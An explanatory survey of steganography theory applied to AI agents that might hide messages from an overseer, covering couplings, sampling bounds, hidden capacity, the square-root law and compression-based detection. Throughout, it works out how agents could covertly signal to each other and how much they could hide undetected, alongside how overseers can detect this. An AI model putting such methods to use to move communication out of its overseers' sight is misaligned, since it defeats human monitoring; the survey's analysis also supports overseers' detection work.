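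Hopper and colleagues also proved a converse about sampling. If an efficient program hides payloads securely in some channel without outside help, its output for a random key and a random payload must be indistinguishable from honest messages, or the overseer could detect it. The program therefore also generates realistic innocent messages. They conclude that anyone who wants to hide things in a channel can concentrate on learning to imitate it. In 2009 hardly anyone could imitate ordinary written correspondence by machine, but language models are now built to do so.

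Computational security also allows agents to start without a shared secret. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) showed in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* that, under cryptographic assumptions, AI agents from different organisations can undetectably hold whole conversations this way.

### What every perfect scheme looks like

The one-time pad is perfectly secure when the covertext is uniformly random, but most covertext isn't. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which schemes are perfectly secure for covertext with any known distribution, and which of those carry the most hidden information.

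Their answer uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a table of probabilities for pairs of outcomes, in which the row totals give one distribution and the column totals give the other. Suppose honest agents write "nearly" three times out of four and "almost" otherwise. The sender has one encrypted bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One possible coupling is:

| Encrypted bit | "nearly" | "almost" | Total |
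|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

A sender that follows this table writes "nearly" when its bit is 0 and picks one of the two words by coin toss when its bit is 1. The bottom row shows that the overseer sees the word "nearly" three quarters of the time, exactly as it would from honest agents. A receiver that reads "almost" learns that the bit is 1, but one that reads "nearly" learns only that 0 is twice as likely as 1.

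Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme for hiding ciphertext is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling of this kind. The proof is short. Any scheme determines how likely each stegotext is for each ciphertext, and these probabilities fill in the table. The row totals are correct because the ciphertext is uniform by construction. The column totals give the distribution of stegotext, and perfect security means that this distribution equals that of covertext.

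A second theorem identifies the best of these tables. The information that the stegotext S gives the receiver about the ciphertext X is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where H(X, S) is the entropy of the whole table. The encryption fixes H(X), and perfect security fixes H(S), so the only way to convey more is to make H(X, S) smaller. A scheme therefore carries the most information exactly when it follows a minimum-entropy coupling, the table with the lowest entropy among all those with the required totals. In the example, H(X) is 1 bit, H(S) is 0.811 and the table's entropy is 1.5, which leaves 0.311 bits per report. No other table for one encrypted bit does better. A sender that starts from two encrypted bits can write "almost" for one of their four values and "nearly" for the other three. That conveys 0.811 bits, which is all the entropy the choice of wording has.

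Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large tables, but this is only a minor obstacle for the sender. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) reports that a fast greedy method comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. A poor approximation reduces the sender's capacity but doesn't weaken security, because the totals in the table are still exact.

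Even a fast method can't fill in a table with a column for every possible page of text, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues build the coupling one token at a time. At each step, they use the model's probabilities for the next token and update what the receiver would know so far. The result is still a proper coupling, but its efficiency isn't guaranteed. They tested the method with the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The relative entropy between stegotext and covertext was about as small as the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods produced values many orders of magnitude larger, and the new method also generally carried more bits per step. Sokota and colleagues later extended the approach to pairs of arbitrary distributions, so the payload no longer needs to look like independent random bits.

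These schemes have practical drawbacks. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sometimes decodes bits incorrectly, and it is hard to use because coupling over a language model's whole vocabulary at every step requires so much computation. Neither problem makes the hidden content easier for the overseer to detect.

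The theorem assumes that everyone, including the sender, knows the exact distribution of covertext, but nobody knows that distribution for text written by people.

### Channels that resist hiding

Hiding requires many samples if the sender can obtain innocent messages but doesn't know their probabilities. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that such a sender needs on the order of 2^w samples for every message that hides w bits. The paper's example is someone with a camera in a city, who can take as many photographs as necessary but has no formula for generating one.

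Roughly, if each message carries w bits, the receiver must sort messages into 2^w groups, one for each possible payload. The sender doesn't know in advance which photograph will land in the right group, so it keeps taking them until one does, which takes about 2^w attempts.

Dedić and colleagues studied channels in which the innocent messages are a random-looking subset of all possible strings. They showed that a secure sender in such a channel must sample almost everything it sends, and can't save effort by inventing messages instead. If H of the S possible strings are innocent, an invented message is innocent with probability at most H/S. For example, if one string in a thousand is innocent, an overseer that can recognise innocent messages would expose an invented one 999 times out of 1,000.

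For a scheme that is almost perfectly secure and reliable, the lower bound is about 2^w/(2e), or 0.18 × 2^w, samples per message. Ten hidden bits require at least 188 samples, 20 bits about 193,000, and 40 bits about 200 billion. Dedić and colleagues also constructed schemes that need about 2^w samples, so the bound is close to the number actually needed.

The exponent depends on the number of bits per message, though, not the total. A sender that hides 10 bits in each of 1,000 messages needs about a million samples to send 10,000 bits. Hiding all 10,000 bits in one message would take 2^10,000 samples.

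This theorem shows that no single scheme works on every channel, but every channel in the proof has a scheme that works well on that channel alone. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) set out to close this gap in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*. In an example of the gap from Hopper and colleagues, each innocent message is a point on a curve that the sender doesn't know. A sender with too few samples can't find any further points, so it can't invent a message. With slightly more samples, it can calculate the whole curve and write whatever it likes. The obstacle is the sender's ignorance of the channel, which a scheme designed for that channel removes.

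Berndt and Liśkiewicz used digital signatures to build one channel that would defeat every efficient scheme, including those designed for it. Digital signatures use a secret key to sign messages and a public key that anyone can use to verify the signatures. In their channel, the first message is a public key, and every later message is a random text with a valid signature. The sender can obtain as many signed texts as it has time for, but it doesn't have the secret key.

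An overseer can verify every signature, so the sender can't risk an invalid one. To hide many bits per message, the sender needs far more different messages than it could sample, so it must produce some signed texts nobody gave it. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is forgery, so any efficient hiding scheme with a useful rate would contain a method for forging signatures. Berndt and Liśkiewicz chose a signature scheme that is secure if any one-way function exists. So if one-way functions exist, efficient hiding at a useful rate is impossible in this channel. They call the channel artificial but note that it closely resembles signed email.

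The sender can still leak information slowly by choosing among the messages it has sampled. The number of bits it can hide in each message grows with the logarithm of the key length. Berndt and Liśkiewicz point out that this limit cannot be lowered, because the sampling schemes of Hopper and of Dedić and their colleagues already reach it in any channel with enough randomness, if one-way functions exist.

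Their paper also corrects the widely repeated claim by Hopper and colleagues that, given access to samples, secure hiding is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Berndt and Liśkiewicz had already found a scheme that doesn't assume one-way functions exist, but its running time is unrealistic. The signature channel shows that the equivalence also fails for efficient schemes at a useful rate. Whether such schemes can hide messages depends on the channel as much as the cryptography, and on the signature channel the existence of one-way functions prevents hiding.

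Entropy alone doesn't make a channel easy to use either, but for simple sources, hiding can be perfect even if nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses between "nearly" and "almost" in each report, independently of its other choices. In a pair of reports, "nearly, almost" is exactly as likely as "almost, nearly", however often the agent uses each word. A sender can therefore use an encrypted bit to set the order in each mixed pair without changing the distribution. If "nearly" has probability 3/4, this hides an average of 3/16 of a bit per report. Ryabko and Ryabko extended the idea to longer blocks, where the rate approaches the full entropy of 0.811 bits per report, and to sources with limited memory, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones.

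In *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009), the same two researchers showed that some sources do not allow this. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Ryabko and Ryabko consider a source that picks, with equal probability, one string from a set containing half of all n-bit strings. Its entropy is n − 1 bits, one less than the maximum. But they choose the set to be as irregular as possible, so describing it takes about 2ⁿ bits, one for each n-bit string to record whether it is in the set.

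A perfectly secure sender must replace the covertext it receives with another string from the set. To hide a fixed fraction of n bits, it must be able to do this for a large part of the set, so its program must in effect contain a description of that part and therefore grow exponentially with n. For 40-bit strings, a full description of the set takes about 137 gigabytes, and each additional bit doubles that size. A shared key doesn't help unless it is just as long. Sampling doesn't help either, because a simple scheme would need exponentially many samples, much as Dedić and colleagues found for their sender.

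Ryabko and Ryabko note that two people can still agree beforehand that one letter means yes and another means no, but the number of letters they need grows exponentially with the number of bits they want to convey.

### Which of these obstacles agents face

In each of these results, the sender lacks access to something it needs, which may be the channel's probabilities, the signing key or the list of valid messages. An agent that writes with a language model usually has what it needs, because the model that produces its honest messages also gives their probability distribution.

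Hopper and colleagues call access to samples the weakest point of their constructions. Their proofs require a source that gives independent samples and that the sender can rewind to an earlier point in the conversation. A human writer cannot meet either requirement, because someone who has just written one version of a letter will remember it while writing the next. Hopper and colleagues warn that a real overseer would exploit this. A language model meets both requirements, because it can be run repeatedly on the same context with fresh random numbers, and each run produces an independent sample.

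The bound of Dedić and colleagues applies only to senders that know nothing about the channel beyond samples and a limit on its entropy. They say that other schemes can be much more efficient. A program that runs the model can read the probability of every next token and use a coupling, so it doesn't have to search. Even a program that can only sample could do so one token at a time. Where the text leaves enough choice to hide one bit per token, each bit takes about two draws, so 1,000 tokens take about 2,000 draws. The bound still affects a sender that can obtain only finished replies, perhaps because it uses a commercial service that doesn't provide probabilities or allow continuations. To hide 10 bits in one reply, such a sender would have to generate about 1,000 replies and discard nearly all of them.

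The irregular sources of Ryabko and Ryabko do not resemble a language model either. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, however long the messages are. The description of an irregular source grows with message length and exceeds that size once messages reach about 37 bits, which is shorter than a five-letter word in ordinary encoding.

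Signatures are the obstacle most likely to remain. Agents sometimes pass on material that they cannot produce themselves, such as signed receipts, certificates or test results from a system with its own signing key. An agent forwarding this material is in the position that Berndt and Liśkiewicz describe. It can signal by choosing which record to forward, but it can't write a payload into the record. A choice among 1,000 equally suitable records conveys about 10 bits. This protection disappears if the agent holds the signing key, since it can then sign any text it likes.

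The overseer can rely on none of these obstacles when an ideal compressor has turned the messages into uniform bits. The set of innocent messages then contains every string, so H equals S and the bound of Dedić and colleagues no longer applies. They note that the sender doesn't need any samples, because it already knows the channel completely. The source is also as simple as possible, since a very short program can generate random bits. The best coupling is to send the ciphertext unchanged.

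These theorems don't rule out detection by an overseer that knows more than the conversation history. In all of them, the "channel" is the distribution of honest messages given that history, and a sender is undetectable only to an overseer that can't predict honest messages any better than this distribution does. The overseer that has checked the disk can predict them better, so an agent that matches the general frequency of status reports is imitating the wrong distribution.

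The sender therefore has to guess how much the overseer knows, and small errors in the sender's model of honest text add up. If that model is off by 0.001 bits per token, the relative entropy reaches about 10 bits over 10,000 tokens, and Cachin's bound then offers little protection. To exploit this, an overseer would still need a better model of honest agents than the sender has. Agents that run the same model for both honest and hidden messages may not make this error at all.

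The theorems also assume that somebody runs the hiding program. In most agent systems, the software around the model draws the random numbers that select each token, and the model has no influence on them. An agent could follow a coupling only if it controlled that software or generated its message with another program, for instance by writing and running code. A developer who wants two agents to communicate secretly can easily arrange this. None of these proofs shows that a model would do it on its own, and a clumsier method improvised by a model might leave detectable traces.

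### What the proofs assume

The results on one-time pads and couplings hold against any amount of computing power, provided the key is truly random and long enough. The results on short keys assume that one-way functions exist, and a working scheme must also rely on a particular function that people believe is one-way because years of attempts to break it have failed. A later attempt could succeed. For example, a large enough quantum computer could efficiently reverse the multiplication of large primes, using a factoring algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

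If someone breaks the one-way function that a hiding scheme relies on, the proof no longer applies to messages that agents have already sent, and an overseer that kept them may be able to find the payloads. Agents could protect later messages by switching to another one-way function, because the theorem of Hopper and colleagues holds for any of them.

For uniformly random messages, Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that efficient hiding with a short key and a useful rate is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. An overseer could therefore rule out such hiding only if no one-way functions existed. Secure digital signatures and short-key encryption would then be impossible too, because both exist exactly when one-way functions do.

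## How many hidden bits can a random-looking channel carry?

An undetectable payload may still be tiny, so an overseer also needs to know how much hidden content could get through. The hidden capacity of a channel is the largest number of hidden bits it can carry under a stated limit on detection. This capacity grows in proportion to the traffic if the sender can imitate honest messages exactly, but usually only with the square root of the traffic if the imitation is slightly wrong. In the second case, a hundred times as many messages can carry only about ten times as many hidden bits.

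### The limit under perfect security

Let O stand for whatever the overseer knows, which might be the code table, the conversation so far or the state of the disk. Perfect security against this overseer means that, given O, the stegotext S has the same distribution as the honest message C. The two then have the same entropy given O. The receiver has to recover the payload from the stegotext and the key, and no message can convey more than its own entropy. So

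hidden bits ≤ H(S | O) = H(C | O)

where H(C | O) is the average number of bits it takes to describe the honest message to someone who already knows O. For the hundred independent status reports, that is 300 bits if the overseer has only the code table, and zero if it has checked the disk and permits only one wording. No scheme, however clever, can do better without giving up perfect security.

According to Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, it is well established that the largest perfectly secure payload equals the entropy of the covertext source. For most sources of interest, entropy grows in proportion to the length of the covertext, so a sender can hide bits at a constant rate per symbol with perfect security.

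The sender can approach this limit without knowing the source's probabilities. The trick of swapping "nearly, almost" for "almost, nearly" comes from Ryabko and Ryabko's *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, which shows that it hides ½(1 − Σ p²) bits per symbol, where the sum is over the symbols' probabilities p. This is half the chance that two symbols differ, so it never exceeds half a bit.

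Longer blocks can hide more bits per symbol. If a source draws its symbols independently, every rearrangement of a block is as likely as the original. The sender can list the rearrangements in an agreed order and send the one whose position in the list encodes the payload. The block "bac" has six rearrangements. Since six is not a power of two, the sender splits the list into a group of four and a group of two. The sender uses the group of four with probability 4/6, which hides two bits, and otherwise uses the group of two, which hides one. This averages 5/3 bits per block, and each rearrangement still appears with probability 1/6.

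Ryabko and Ryabko proved that the splitting loses at most two bits per block, which matters less as blocks get longer. By their formula, agents that write "nearly" three times out of four can hide at least about 0.75 of the available 0.811 bits per report with blocks of 100 reports, and 0.80 with blocks of 1,000. If each symbol depends on the previous k symbols, Ryabko and Ryabko use only rearrangements that preserve the block's first and last k symbols and the number of times each run of k + 1 symbols occurs.

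The symbols can also be whole messages. A thousand different messages can be sent in 1,000! possible orders, so their order alone could carry about 8,500 bits without changing their text. This works only if the messages are independent and every order is equally plausible, which is rarely true of reports on the same job.

### Keeping the honest message intact

These schemes let the sender replace one message with another, but an agent has less freedom when its receiver needs the honest message. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) models this as a limit on distortion, where the stegotext may differ from the honest message by at most D on average. The paper assumes that the source draws its symbols independently.

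If the overseer is passive and the sender may choose any covertext, the capacity is the full entropy H(C). If distortion is limited, the capacity is the largest value of H(S | C) that any perfectly secure method allows, where H(S | C) is the uncertainty about the stegotext that remains for someone who knows the honest message. Wang and Moulin show that this capacity can't exceed H(C) − R(D), where R(D) is the fewest bits a lossy compressor needs to describe the honest message to within distortion D.

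For fair random bits, with distortion measured as the share of bits that the sender flips, the capacity equals this bound. It comes to

h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D)

bits per bit sent. A sender that may flip 11 percent of the bits can hide half a bit in each. At 50 percent the stegotext has nothing to do with the honest message, and the capacity reaches one full bit. At zero distortion it is zero.

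The last of these values applies to most compressed messages, because a single flipped bit can garble much of what follows. If the receiver has to decompress the message correctly, the compressed bits have no room for a hidden payload. The sender has to add the payload before compression, through its choice of content or wording.

Wang and Moulin also found that when the covertext is uniform, a sender with perfect security, which must stay close to the original and also match its distribution exactly, can hide as much as one that only has to stay close, as in watermarking. An active overseer who flips a fifth of the bits at random would cut the maximum from 1 bit to 0.28, but would also ruin compressed messages that hide nothing.

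### Two upper bounds

Anderson and Petitcolas give two ways to estimate how much hidden information the choice of wording can carry. Their example is a sender working under cover at a news agency, who must give a reasonably truthful account of events but can choose how to write it. The hidden capacity is at most the entropy of the permitted encodings minus the entropy of the permitted contents. For the hundred status reports with two equally likely wordings each, this limit is 100 bits, as before.

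Their other bound is the difference in size between lossless and lossy compression, since only a lossless compressor has to record which of several equivalent wordings the sender chose. Rinberg and colleagues compressed text to about 7 percent of its original size without a succinct rewrite and below 4 percent with one, which gives a rough idea of the gap. For a text of 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, the gap is at least 2,400 bits.

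Anderson and Petitcolas call this "an upper bound rather than a safety bound". It doesn't guarantee that 2,400 hidden bits, or even 24, would go undetected. If honest agents prefer certain wordings, a detector may catch a sender that ignores those preferences, even if its payload is much smaller.

The overseer can't rely on the number either. Real compressors only estimate the shortest possible lengths, and the difference between two estimates can be too small as well as too large. If a lossy compressor records the order of items in a list when the order is irrelevant, the estimated difference will be too small, and the agents can hide bits in the order without the overseer counting them. Both bounds also assume that the honest content has to arrive. An agent willing to send a false report can also use the entropy of the content.

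### The square-root law

Anderson and Petitcolas noted that the more stegotext the overseer sees, the better it can estimate what is normal, so the safe rate of hiding might tend to zero. Later work established how fast that rate falls.

Suppose a sender disturbs a share p of n symbols. At p = 0 the relative entropy between honest and disturbed traffic is zero, and it can't be negative, so the curve has its lowest point there and starts out flat. For small p the cost per symbol is therefore about ap², where a depends on how unusual the disturbed symbols look. The costs of independent symbols add up to anp². To keep the total below a limit ε, the sender needs

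anp² ≤ ε, and therefore np ≤ √(ε/a) × √n

The number of symbols it can safely disturb, np, grows only as √n, and the share p shrinks towards zero.

Filler derives this for a source of independent bits. Suppose honest agents write "nearly" in their status reports three times out of four, and a careless sender overwrites some of these choices with encrypted bits, which produce "nearly" only half the time. Here a is about 0.24. If ε is 0.1 bits, then by Cachin's bound an overseer that raises no false alarms can catch the sender at most 7 percent of the time. The sender can then overwrite about 64 of 10,000 choices, or 645 of a million. A sender that matched the honest frequencies exactly could hide up to about 8,100 bits in the 10,000 choices and 811,000 in the million.

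The overseer can exploit this simply by counting "nearly"s. If the sender overwrites 1 percent of the choices, the expected count falls by 0.0025n, while the standard deviation of the count is about 0.43√n. At 1.1 million reports, the shift is six times the standard deviation, so a threshold halfway between the two expected counts gives a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 0.1 percent each. Filler proved that both error rates tend to zero whenever p shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If p shrinks faster than that, the relative entropy tends to zero.

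An overseer can detect hidden content even when the average relative entropy per symbol is low. Wang and Moulin point out that this average can tend to zero while the total grows without limit, in which case the overseer's error rate also tends to zero.

A sender can convey more by also encoding information in the positions of the changes. With 64 changes among 10,000 choices, the positions could convey up to about 560 bits. This raises the limit from order √n to order √n log n, but the rate per symbol still tends to zero as n grows.

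The law also assumes that an honest agent could have sent each disturbed symbol. If honest agents never write "almost", the overseer can detect hidden content from the first "almost", and the safe payload doesn't grow with the traffic.

### The law in files

Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler and Jessica Fridrich developed the square root law for digital files. According to Filler, Ker showed that the safe payload in a batch of independent files grows as the square root of the number of files. Spreading a payload over more files therefore doesn't get around the law. Neighbouring pixels in a picture are not independent, so *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the proof to covertexts in which each element depends on the previous one. In Filler's version of this proof, the sender changes each element independently, and the hiding method is not perfectly secure.

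*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments that agree closely with the theory under four detection methods. Filler reproduces one set of results for JPEG images with roughly 16,000 to 250,000 usable coefficients, the numbers the hiding program can change. The experimenters looked for the largest payload that kept a detector's average error at a fixed level. This payload grew as image size to the power 0.532 for an error of 10 percent and 0.535 for 25 percent. An exponent of 1 would have meant growth in proportion to size.

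The constant in front of √n is harder to determine. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) concludes that the law is not usable as it stands, because a uniform picture hides much less than a highly textured one of the same size. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls the law a rule of thumb that has been a robust guide. An overseer can use it to judge how the risk changes as traffic grows, but not to calculate how many bits a particular channel can hide.

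### Silent channels and busy ones

A similar law holds for radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender that is normally silent, so an overseer normally hears only noise. To stay hidden, the sender transmits so weakly that the overseer cannot reliably tell its signal from noise.

If the signal has power P and the overseer's noise has power N, each symbol adds about 0.36 (P/N)² bits of relative entropy. The information that reaches the receiver is proportional to P. The sender must reduce P as 1/√n to keep the total relative entropy fixed, so it can send about n × 1/√n = √n bits in n symbols. Bash and colleagues proved that if a sender tries to send more, either a simple power meter will detect the signal or the receiver will be unable to decode the message. There is no extra factor of log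 n here, because the receiver's channel is also noisy and the sender has to use symbols for error correction.

The sender must also know a minimum level for the overseer's noise; otherwise the number of bits it can safely hide grows more slowly than √n. Sender and receiver normally need a shared secret too. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that for one broad class of channels a secret of about √n bits is enough, and that the two need no secret if the receiver's channel is better than the overseer's.

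The √n rule for radio has an exception that is important for agents. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proved the rule for channels where no mixture of the non-silent symbols looks like silence to the overseer. Where such a mixture exists, the sender can transmit it and reproduce silence exactly, so the √n limit does not apply.

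Agents on a shared job are rarely silent, so transmitting is not suspicious in itself. Hou and Kramer (2013), in *Effective Secrecy*, define stealth for channels of this kind. They compare what the overseer observes, Z, with the distribution Q that it expects when the sender transmits nothing meaningful. Q can be the distribution of ordinary busy traffic. If M is the payload and P stands for the actual distributions, then

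D(P_MZ ‖ P_M Q) = I(M; Z) + D(P_Z ‖ Q)

I(M; Z) measures how much the overseer learns about the payload, and D(P_Z ‖ Q) measures how far the traffic departs from what the overseer expects. Hou and Kramer proved that both can tend to zero while the sender transmits at a steady rate. The best test is then no better than guessing, however long the overseer listens. Requiring stealth as well as secrecy does not lower the highest achievable rate.

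That rate depends on the receiver having a clearer view of the signal than the overseer. If both see the same bits, as they usually do with agents, the formula gives zero. But Hou and Kramer also give an example in which D(P_Z ‖ Q) tends to zero while I(M; Z) does not, so a sender can hide the fact that it is sending a message without keeping the message secret. Agents that share a key can get secrecy from encryption and still hide a payload at a steady rate. The simplest case is sending ciphertext on a channel that normally carries uniform bits.

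A stealthy sender must know what the overseer expects. *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint* (2025) explicitly assumes that the sender and receiver know the distribution the overseer expects, though the overseer may choose any distribution. If each payload produces that distribution, the overseer can't tell payloads apart, so the payload is also secret. *Identification Codes and Post-Shannon Communication* (2026) adds that stealth rules out some ways of transmitting that are secret but don't look normal.

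### Which rule applies to compressed messages

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square-root law as universal, since other models allow a payload proportional to n. It attributes the difference mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. In the file experiments, the sender makes small changes to a photograph that it could not have generated. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender with write access to the covertext can exceed the square-root limit, even if the overseer knows the honest distribution perfectly. Agents write their own messages, so they often have this access.

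The linear rule therefore applies to a compressed channel if the sender can reproduce the distribution that the overseer expects. An ideal compressor ensures this when the overseer sees only bits. The sender can also do this when the overseer can decompress the messages, as long as the overseer can't predict honest content better than the sender can.

The square-root rule applies if the overseer can measure errors in the sender's imitation of honest traffic, or if the sender transmits when the channel should be idle. A sender with a slightly wrong model can lower its risk of detection by using the model for only a share p of its messages. The departure from honest traffic then scales with p, and the relative entropy scales with p², as in the derivation above.

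Even a faint error adds up quickly. Suppose an imperfect compressor produces a 1 for 51 percent of its bits, and an agent sends ciphertext instead, which has ones half the time. The relative entropy per bit is

0.51 log₂ (0.51/0.5) + 0.49 log₂ (0.49/0.5) ≈ 0.000289

and it reaches one bit after about 3,470 bits, which is less than half a kilobyte. One bit is still weak evidence. An overseer that counts ones and sets its threshold halfway would have a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 28 percent each. After ten times as much traffic, or 4.3 kilobytes, both fall to about 3 percent.

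### A day of traffic

Suppose the agent sends 1,000 one-kilobyte (8,000-bit) messages a day through this compressor, or 8 million bits a day, and the overseer sees only the bits.

If the sender knows about the bias, it can shape its ciphertext to match it exactly, with 51 percent ones. The capacity is then the entropy of the biased bits, 0.9997 bits per transmitted bit, or about 7,998,000 bits a day. This is only about 2,300 bits a day less than unbiased bits could carry.

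If the sender doesn't know about the bias and fills all its messages with plain ciphertext, it accumulates about 2,300 bits of relative entropy in a day, and the overseer can detect it within the first dozen or so messages. To keep the day's relative entropy below 0.1 bits, the sender can replace only about 0.66 percent of the day's bits, which gives it 53,000 hidden bits. This is 19 times √n, because the bias is so slight that each replaced bit adds very little relative entropy.

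| Sender | Hidden bits in one day | Hidden bits in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bias exactly (linear rule) | 8.0 million | 2.9 billion |
| Ignores the bias, total relative entropy at most 0.1 bits (square-root rule) | 53,000 | 1.0 million |

The yearly figure under the square-root rule assumes that the overseer keeps all the traffic and tests it together. If the overseer tests each day's traffic separately, the sender can hide 53,000 bits every day, or about 19 million a year. Pooling the year's traffic therefore reduces the safe payload by a factor of 19, but it doesn't affect a sender that reproduces the bias exactly. Official limits on covert channels, which cap the number of bits per second, fit the linear rule better, because under the square-root rule the safe rate keeps falling as traffic accumulates.

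The 8 million bits are also available only if the agent sends no honest content. If the messages are compressed prose that must still decompress into true reports, the gap between lossless and lossy compression gives a better estimate of the hidden capacity. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests, that gap was at least three sevenths of the compressed text, which would be about 3.4 million bits a day. Some of those bits encode content that the lossy rewrite dropped, so using them to hide data would change the reports.

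Uncompressed English has much less room for hidden bits per kilobyte than compressed text. At the 0.66 bits per character that Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, 1,000 one-kilobyte messages have an entropy of about 660,000 bits. An ideal compressor would shrink them to about 83 kilobytes in total without changing their entropy. The hidden capacity rises to 8 million bits only if the agent uses the saved space to send twelve times as much text.

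## What can compression and randomness tests reveal?

A good compressor shrinks a kilobyte of English to about a twelfth of its size, but it can't shrink a kilobyte of ciphertext. An overseer can use this difference to look for hidden content without knowing how anyone hid it. The overseer compresses each message, compares how much it shrinks with how much innocent messages shrink, and investigates the messages that differ.

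### Comparing compressed lengths

For the agent that repeats its previous status report nine times out of ten, the overseer first collects honest runs of 100 reports and fits a compressor to them. An ideal compressor uses about 0.15 bits for a repeated report and 6.1 bits for a changed one. Honest runs compress to 77 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 18 because some runs contain more changes than others.

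Next, the overseer sets limits above and below the average, for example three standard deviations away, at 24 and 130 bits. It then compresses every new run and flags those outside the limits. If an agent sends 300 bits of ciphertext in place of its reports, the decoded reports hardly ever repeat. Because the compressor is designed for reports that repeat often, it needs about 536 bits to encode them, more than the original 300.

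The lower limit matters too. A run in which the report never changes takes only 18 bits, and an honest agent produces one about once in 34,000 runs. The agent may be stuck, or it may be sending a fixed script while signaling in another way, such as through the timing of its messages.

A small payload is harder to detect. If it adds ten bits of entropy to a run, the compressed length rises by ten bits, which is well within the normal standard deviation of 18 bits. If every run carries such a payload, the total length over 13 runs is 130 bits more than expected, or twice the standard deviation of that total, and the evidence gets stronger with more runs. A payload that replaces a choice the honest agent would have made at random adds nothing to the length, no matter how many runs the overseer collects.

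The method also fails if the honest reports are independent and equally likely, because neither they nor ciphertext will compress. It fails for the same reason on the 77-bit messages from agents that already use the ideal compressor. The overseer can only detect the loss of structure that honest messages would have had.

In practice nobody has the ideal compressor for a source, but the overseer can use an ordinary one. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) argues that everyday programs such as zip and rar can serve directly as statistical tests, because they detect many kinds of hidden regularity that nobody has to specify in advance.

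### Detectors built on file compressors

*Effective Steganography Detection Based On Data Compression* (Nechta, 2010) applied this approach to Texto, a program that turns a payload into text resembling English. A person would notice that the text usually makes no sense, but nobody can read all the traffic on a network.

Nechta's detector appends 400 bytes of the suspect text to each of two reference texts and compresses both with bzip2. The suspect text shares more patterns with the reference whose archive grows less. In a toy example, adding 50 characters increases one archive by 45 and the other by only 20, so the added characters are more like the second text. The detector classifies the suspect text by comparing the two results with thresholds that Nechta found by experiment.

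Nechta tested the detector on 10,000 ordinary texts and 10,000 texts from Texto, which hid random-looking data in place of ciphertext. It raised no false alarms and missed two of the Texto texts. An earlier method for detecting Texto's output needed 5 kilobytes of text, and its false-alarm and miss rates added up to as much as 7 percent. Nechta's detector needs no dictionary or grammar rules and takes at most half a second.

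These results are excellent, but Texto is a weak method of hiding messages. Its output has distinctive patterns, and the detector had reference material that showed them. The results don't show how well the same test would detect a payload in text that follows a language model's probabilities. That task requires detectors trained on such text.

Several studies have used compressors to look for hidden data in pictures. *A Method for Detecting Hidden Information Based on Data Compression* (Zhilkin, Melentsova and Ryabko, 2007; title translated from Russian) reported better detection in uncompressed BMP files than earlier methods. *A new compression-based method for estimating lsb replacement rate* (Monarev and Pestunov, 2011) estimated how much of a picture carries hidden data. For noisy colour pictures, its estimates could be better than those of one of the best existing methods, depending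 on the compressor.

Monarev and Pestunov's later paper, *Efficient Steganography Detection by Means of Compression-Based Integral Classifier* (2018), shows most clearly how detection depends on structure. They took 10,000 greyscale photographs and embedded a payload in a copy of each. They then compressed all the pictures, sorted them into five groups by compressed size, and trained a separate classifier on each group. The classifiers used standard image statistics, so compression only determined which classifier examined each picture.

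When a program called HUGO hid 0.1 bits per pixel in pictures, the detection error (the average of the false alarm and miss rates) was 1 percent for the most compressible fifth of the pictures. The error rose to 17, 21 and 34 percent in the next three fifths and to 46 percent in the least compressible fifth, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the payload was four times as large, the error fell to 19 percent in the least compressible fifth and to almost zero in the most compressible.

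Sorting the pictures lowered the overall error at the smaller payload from 35 percent for the best single classifier to 24 percent for the five classifiers together. The overseer could also use the sorting to tell which verdicts to distrust, but a sender who can choose the picture will pick one from the last group.

### Traffic that is too regular or too random

An overseer can run a compressor on any data it can record, including the times at which messages arrive. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built a channel that carries hidden data in the timing of network packets. In each short interval, the sender either transmits a packet to signal 1 or stays silent to signal 0. The hidden data still gets through if the overseer inspects or even rewrites the contents of every packet.

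The fixed interval makes the channel detectable because the delays between packets cluster around a few values. Cabuk, Shields and Brodley again distinguished such channels from legitimate traffic in a follow-up paper, *IP covert channel detection*, using compressibility as one measure. They wrote each delay as a short code with two significant digits and compressed 2,000 delays at a time with gzip. Delays from web traffic shrank by a factor of about 3.3, and those from the covert channel by 5.8 to 7.0. The payload made the traffic easier to compress here, so an overseer looking only for messages that compress badly would have missed the channel.

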